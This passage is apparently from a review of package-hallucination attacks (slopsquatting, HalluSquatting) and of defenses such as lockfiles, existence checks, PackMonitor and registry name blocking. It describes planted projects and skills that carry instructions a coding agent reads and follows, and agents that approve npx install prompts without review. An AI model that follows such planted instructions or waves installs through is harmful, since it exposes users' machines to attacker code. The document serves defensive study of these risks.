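Researchers have extended the idea beyond packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and can run commands, to download a project from GitHub. A project's GitHub address includes its owner's account name, but people often remember only the project's name, so the agent has to supply the owner's. If it guesses wrong, an attacker may be able to register the account it guessed. The researchers call this "adversarial hallucination squatting", or HalluSquatting.

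They asked six models for the download command for ten popular projects from 2025 and five from 2013 to 2018, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of those about the old ones, probably because most of the recent projects appeared after the models' training data ended. An attacker could use only the errors that named an account nobody had registered, which made up 27% of the answers about recent projects. These rates are for models answering from memory. In one coding agent, four of six models usually searched the web first, and they gave the wrong address in only 1.5 to 8% of cases.

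The same problem affected skills, which are add-ons that give an AI assistant new instructions and tools. The researchers asked an assistant called OpenClaw to install 14 skills, ten times each, and in 127 of the 140 attempts it chose a name that nobody had registered. It had often shortened the skill's name or guessed the identifier from its title, which are mistakes a person could also make.

HalluSquatting resembles slopsquatting in that the attacker registers a name that a model is likely to produce by mistake. But in HalluSquatting the user asks for something that exists, and the model gets only its address wrong. The attack also targets the agent itself, because a planted project or skill can contain instructions that the agent reads and follows. The attacker may therefore not need the user to run anything. Spira and colleagues made this work in some trials against every coding agent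 and assistant they attacked.

SecurityWeek's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* made the technique sound further along than it was. The researchers had argued that an attacker could use it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They did not build one, and they carried out the attacks on their own test machines.

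## Which defenses were recommended, and how well they work

Lanyado ended the 2024 post by advising developers to check a model's answer against other sources when they aren't sure of it, particularly if it names a package. Before using an unfamiliar package, they should visit its repository and look at its publication date, maintenance record, community and known vulnerabilities. Lanyado suggested stars and commits as signs of engagement, and recommended a full security scan before the package goes into production.

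By then the package's code may already have run on the developer's computer, because it can run during installation or when a program imports the package. A scan at that stage protects the company's customers more than the developer who followed the chatbot's advice.

Others in the industry mostly recommended measures that companies were supposed to have already. Tozzi (2024), in *Package Hallucination*, an article for the market research firm IDC, proposed three:

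- a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the packages in an application
- tools that scan a codebase for vulnerable or unrecognised packages
- rules requiring developers to validate outside packages before using them

IDC found that only 28% of enterprises generated such inventories automatically. Once someone has identified a package as malicious, an inventory shows which applications contain it, but it doesn't stop anyone from installing the package. Tozzi also pointed out that scanning can miss a package that is harmless at first and fetches malicious code later.

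Dustin Kirkland, a senior vice president at Chainguard, told ITPro in 2025 that slopsquatting was solvable. He suggested verifying registries and signatures, setting a policy on which AI tools employees may use, and automatically checking each package's popularity, age and author. A signature can show who published a package and that nobody has altered it since, but an attacker can sign a package too. Popularity can also mislead, as Lanyado's empty huggingface-cli package had tens of thousands of downloads and a recommendation in an Alibaba README. Its age and author would have been better warnings, since it was new and Hugging Face had not published it.

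### What lockfiles and hash checks protect

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash. Later installs fetch the same versions and reject any file whose hash doesn't match. This protects a project if someone tampers with a package after the developer has chosen it.

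A lockfile doesn't help when a developer first adds the wrong package. If a model invents a name and an attacker has registered it, the installer downloads the attacker's file and records its hash in the lockfile. Every colleague and build server that installs from that lockfile then gets the same malicious file.

A lockfile can still limit the damage from a package that starts out harmless. If the owner later publishes a malicious version, the project keeps the old one until someone updates it. But the lockfile won't stop the old version from downloading malicious code when it runs, which is the case Tozzi described.

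### Why an existence check is not enough

An existence check looks up a package name in a registry before the package is installed. It catches an invented name that nobody has registered, but so does the installer, which gives an error when it can't find a package. The check is more useful earlier, for example before someone copies the name into a README. Once an attacker has registered the name, both the check and the install succeed.

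A name can also belong to an unrelated package. *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files and gets the command `pip install tabula`. PyPI has a package called tabula, but it formats plain-text tables and had its last release in November 2012. The PDF tool is tabula-py. The mistake is easy to make because Python code imports tabula-py as `tabula`.

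Lanyado's checklist works better on this example than an existence check, though some of its items would miss the error. The table compares tabula with a newly registered malicious package.

| Lanyado's check | tabula | A new malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with other sources | Catches the error, because the PDF tool's own instructions name tabula-py | Catches it if the real project's instructions give another name |
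| Maintenance record | Raises suspicion, with no release since 2012 | Raises suspicion, with little or no history |
| Publication date | May reassure, because the package is old | Raises suspicion |
| Community, stars and commits | Probably raise suspicion | Raise suspicion unless the attacker has faked them |
| Known vulnerabilities | Probably finds nothing | Finds nothing until someone reports the package |
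| Security scan | Probably finds nothing, because the package isn't malware | May catch it |

Anyone who visited the package's page would also see what it was for, which would settle the matter.

Schipper took the example from Raj and Sahu's *Names Can Hurt* (2026). Raj and Sahu built a detector that checks whether a name is on PyPI and, if it is, uses a classifier to judge whether the package looks genuine. In tests on two Llama models, the detector raised 179 warnings, 90 of them for names already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu concluded that an existence check alone would miss about half of hallucinated packages.

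That figure is probably too high. Their program collects names from import statements as well as install commands, and six of the names it flagged (pil, faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage) are the correct import names for well-known packages. Those six account for 54 of the 90 warnings, so many may have been about correct code. The names are still a risk if a person or an agent sees an import fail and tries to install a package with the same name.

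The classifier automates part of Lanyado's checklist. Two details, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub, provided 82% of its signal. Attackers could easily add a link and a second maintainer if they knew detectors checked for them.

Existence checks can also reject correct code. `@ember/service` is a valid import in the JavaScript framework Ember, but it comes bundled with Ember's main package and has no separate npm entry. Schipper also looked up 34 package names from install commands that his coding agents had proposed in August 2026. The only one missing was a tool of his own that he had never published. This is one developer's experience, but it suggests that current agents may seldom try to install packages that don't exist.

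### How often someone claims an invented name

Churilov's 2026 study helps estimate how often an existence check would let an invented name through. In April, he gave the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues' study to DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected 199,840 answers. In November, he looked up the suspect names in the live registries, using two methods for each registry and repeating the checks at least 12 hours later. From these checks, he calculated hallucination rates of 3.6 to 5.0% and counted 2,282 invented names, 104 of them common to all five models.

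These results, from the fourth version of the paper, replace earlier figures that Schipper and others had quoted. Churilov had reported 127 shared names, 53 of which an outsider could register. Many of the names he dropped came from correct import statements. He has not re-estimated how many shared names an outsider could register.

The 104 shared names are under 5% of the total, but they account for 2,699 of the models' 6,363 hallucinated mentions, or about 42%. Asking a second model is therefore a poor way to follow Lanyado's advice to cross-check, because the names that come up most often tend to be ones that other models invent too.

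People registered 25 of the invented names, roughly 1%, within six months, so an existence check in November would still have caught about 99% of them. That figure leaves out names that attackers had registered before April, because Churilov counted only names that were missing from the registries when the models produced them. Of the 25 packages, one contained malware and two were empty (one of these was a declared reservation). Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

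The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. For 13 of these names, npm had replaced the malware with its own placeholder, so anyone following the recommendation would get a harmless package.

### When a coding agent runs the install

Lanyado's advice relies on a person reading the model's answer and deciding what to install. A coding agent can do both itself, and may take the package name from a file that nobody has checked.

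This happened with react-codeshift, as Eriksen (2026) describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, was searching GitHub for commands that use `npx`, a tool that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. He kept finding `npx react-codeshift`, although no such package existed. The name looks like a blend of two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

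He traced it to a single update from October 2025, which added 47 AI-written agent skills to one GitHub project. At least two of them contained the command. By January 2026 it had spread to 237 repositories, mostly through direct copies of the project, and someone had translated the instructions into Japanese.

Eriksen registered the name on 14 January, before an attacker could. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributed to mirrors and scanners, and then one to four a day. He thought the later downloads came from agents following the skills, since unused packages normally drop to zero after the first day. His explanation is plausible, but people could also have run the command, and the chart covers less than a week.

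`npx` asks for confirmation before it installs a new package, but Eriksen says that agents simply approve the request and that most people would too. He recommends reviewing skills as carefully as code, and checking both that a package exists and that the expected person or organisation published it. react-codeshift is now on npm and will pass an existence check, so checking the publisher matters more.

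In 2025, Trend Micro tested whether coding agents avoid inventing package names. It gave 11 ordinary models 100 web programming tasks, then gave the ten tasks that produced the most invented packages to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. Cursor also had tools for looking up documentation and searching the web. Claude Code and Codex CLI roughly halved the number of invented names, and Cursor did better still, but none reached zero. Because Trend Micro chose the tasks where the models had done worst, some of the improvement might have appeared if it had run the same models again.

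A bigger problem is that in three of the five tasks Trend Micro printed, the prompt itself asked for libraries that were not on PyPI, such as GraphitORM and VulcanMind, and the agents included them. These failures resemble the react-codeshift case more than ordinary package hallucination, because the invented name was already in the agent's instructions.

Trend Micro also recommended that agents install packages only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the user deletes afterwards, and that the sandbox connect only to approved network addresses. A sandbox limits what malicious code can reach even when every check on the package name has failed, though it doesn't prevent a wrong install. It no longer helps once someone moves the package into a real application.

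### Keeping invented names out of the answer

Other defenses try to stop the model from producing an invented name. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, by Djire and colleagues, compared seven that don't require retraining the model. The researchers asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. With no defense, the models' average hallucination rate was 29.7%.

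Retrieval, which searches for real packages that suit the task and adds them to the prompt, worked best overall. It lowered the average hallucination rate to 18.1%. The rate fell by about 11 percentage points for Python and by more than 20 for Ruby and Rust, but rose by almost 13 for JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect the increase came from a problem with how their system searched npm. Asking the model to review and correct its own answer lowered the average to 25.6%.

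They also tried prompts that told the model to install and use a made-up package, much as the react-codeshift skills did. With these prompts and no defense, 47 to 93% of the packages in the answers were fake, depending on the model and language. Retrieval or self-review worked best in 29 of 32 combinations, but the share of fake packages in those still ranged from 11 to 87%.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the package hallucination rate to zero. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a set of scored candidates. When the model writes `pip install`, PackMonitor blocks any token that could not lead to a name on an approved list. For instance, a model might start writing `google-protobuf` because Python code imports `google.protobuf`. If `google-protobuf` isn't on the list, the model can't finish writing it.

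The researchers tested PackMonitor on five open models, using a list of all 706,618 names then on PyPI. It cut the share of recommended packages that were invented from 3–8% to zero, but answers took 7 to 28% longer. Scores on a standard programming test didn't change, as expected, since PackMonitor acts only on install commands. Spracklen and colleagues had tried retraining models on correct package names, which left some hallucinations and made the models much worse at programming.

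The result of zero follows from PackMonitor's design, because the model can only write package names from PyPI's list. If an attacker has registered an invented name, that name will be on the list, so PackMonitor would allow it, just as an existence check would. It would also allow tabula. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the recommended packages suited the task, and they tested only chat answers containing `pip install`, not coding agents or files that list a project's packages.

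A company could instead give PackMonitor a list of packages it has vetted, which would keep out an attacker's package as long as the vetting was sound. But PackMonitor has to alter the model's scores while the model generates text, so only people who run the model themselves or the companies that provide it can use this defense.

### Blocking names and using failed-install logs

A registry can block names from being registered, as PyPI does with a private list of prohibited names that it adds to mostly after problems such as spam. The list seems to cover many of the names that models invent, though it isn't designed to predict them. PyPI's security team told Churilov that the list and PyPI's rules on equivalent spellings left 41 of the Python names in his earlier set open to registration. That set had 109 or 121 Python names, depending on which of his counts is right, so more than half were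 unavailable to an attacker.

An existence check returns "not found" for both prohibited and available names. In *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, a discussion on Python's forum, a developer who had failed to register a name that did not appear on PyPI asked how to look up such restrictions. Nobody could offer a working method. This inconveniences honest developers, but it also means that attackers have to try to register each name to find out whether they can use it.

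If the registry hasn't blocked a name, a defender can register it before an attacker does, as Eriksen did. But this is slow when five models can produce more than 2,000 invented names, and it may break the registry's rules. A 2017 draft of PyPI's naming policy, quoted in *RFC: PEP 541 - Package Index Name Retention*, classed an empty package as name squatting. It is better for the registry to block the name, because the install then fails and the developer learns that something is wrong. An empty placeholder installs successfully, and the error appears only when the code tries to use the package.

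A registry could use the logs of failed installs that Nesbitt and Larson discussed to find the missing names that people request most often and block them before anyone claims them. Nesbitt pointed out that an attacker with the same logs could register those names instead, and would also see the names of companies' private packages. A registry can get most of the benefit by acting on its logs without publishing them.

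It is unclear how quickly attackers would use such information. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident on 30 April 2026, and he removed it in November. While it was public, people registered one of the 104 names in his final set and 24 of the other 2,178, about 1% of each group. But few people may have seen the list, and the comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. A leaked registry log would also be more useful to an attacker, because it would show which packages people had tried to install.
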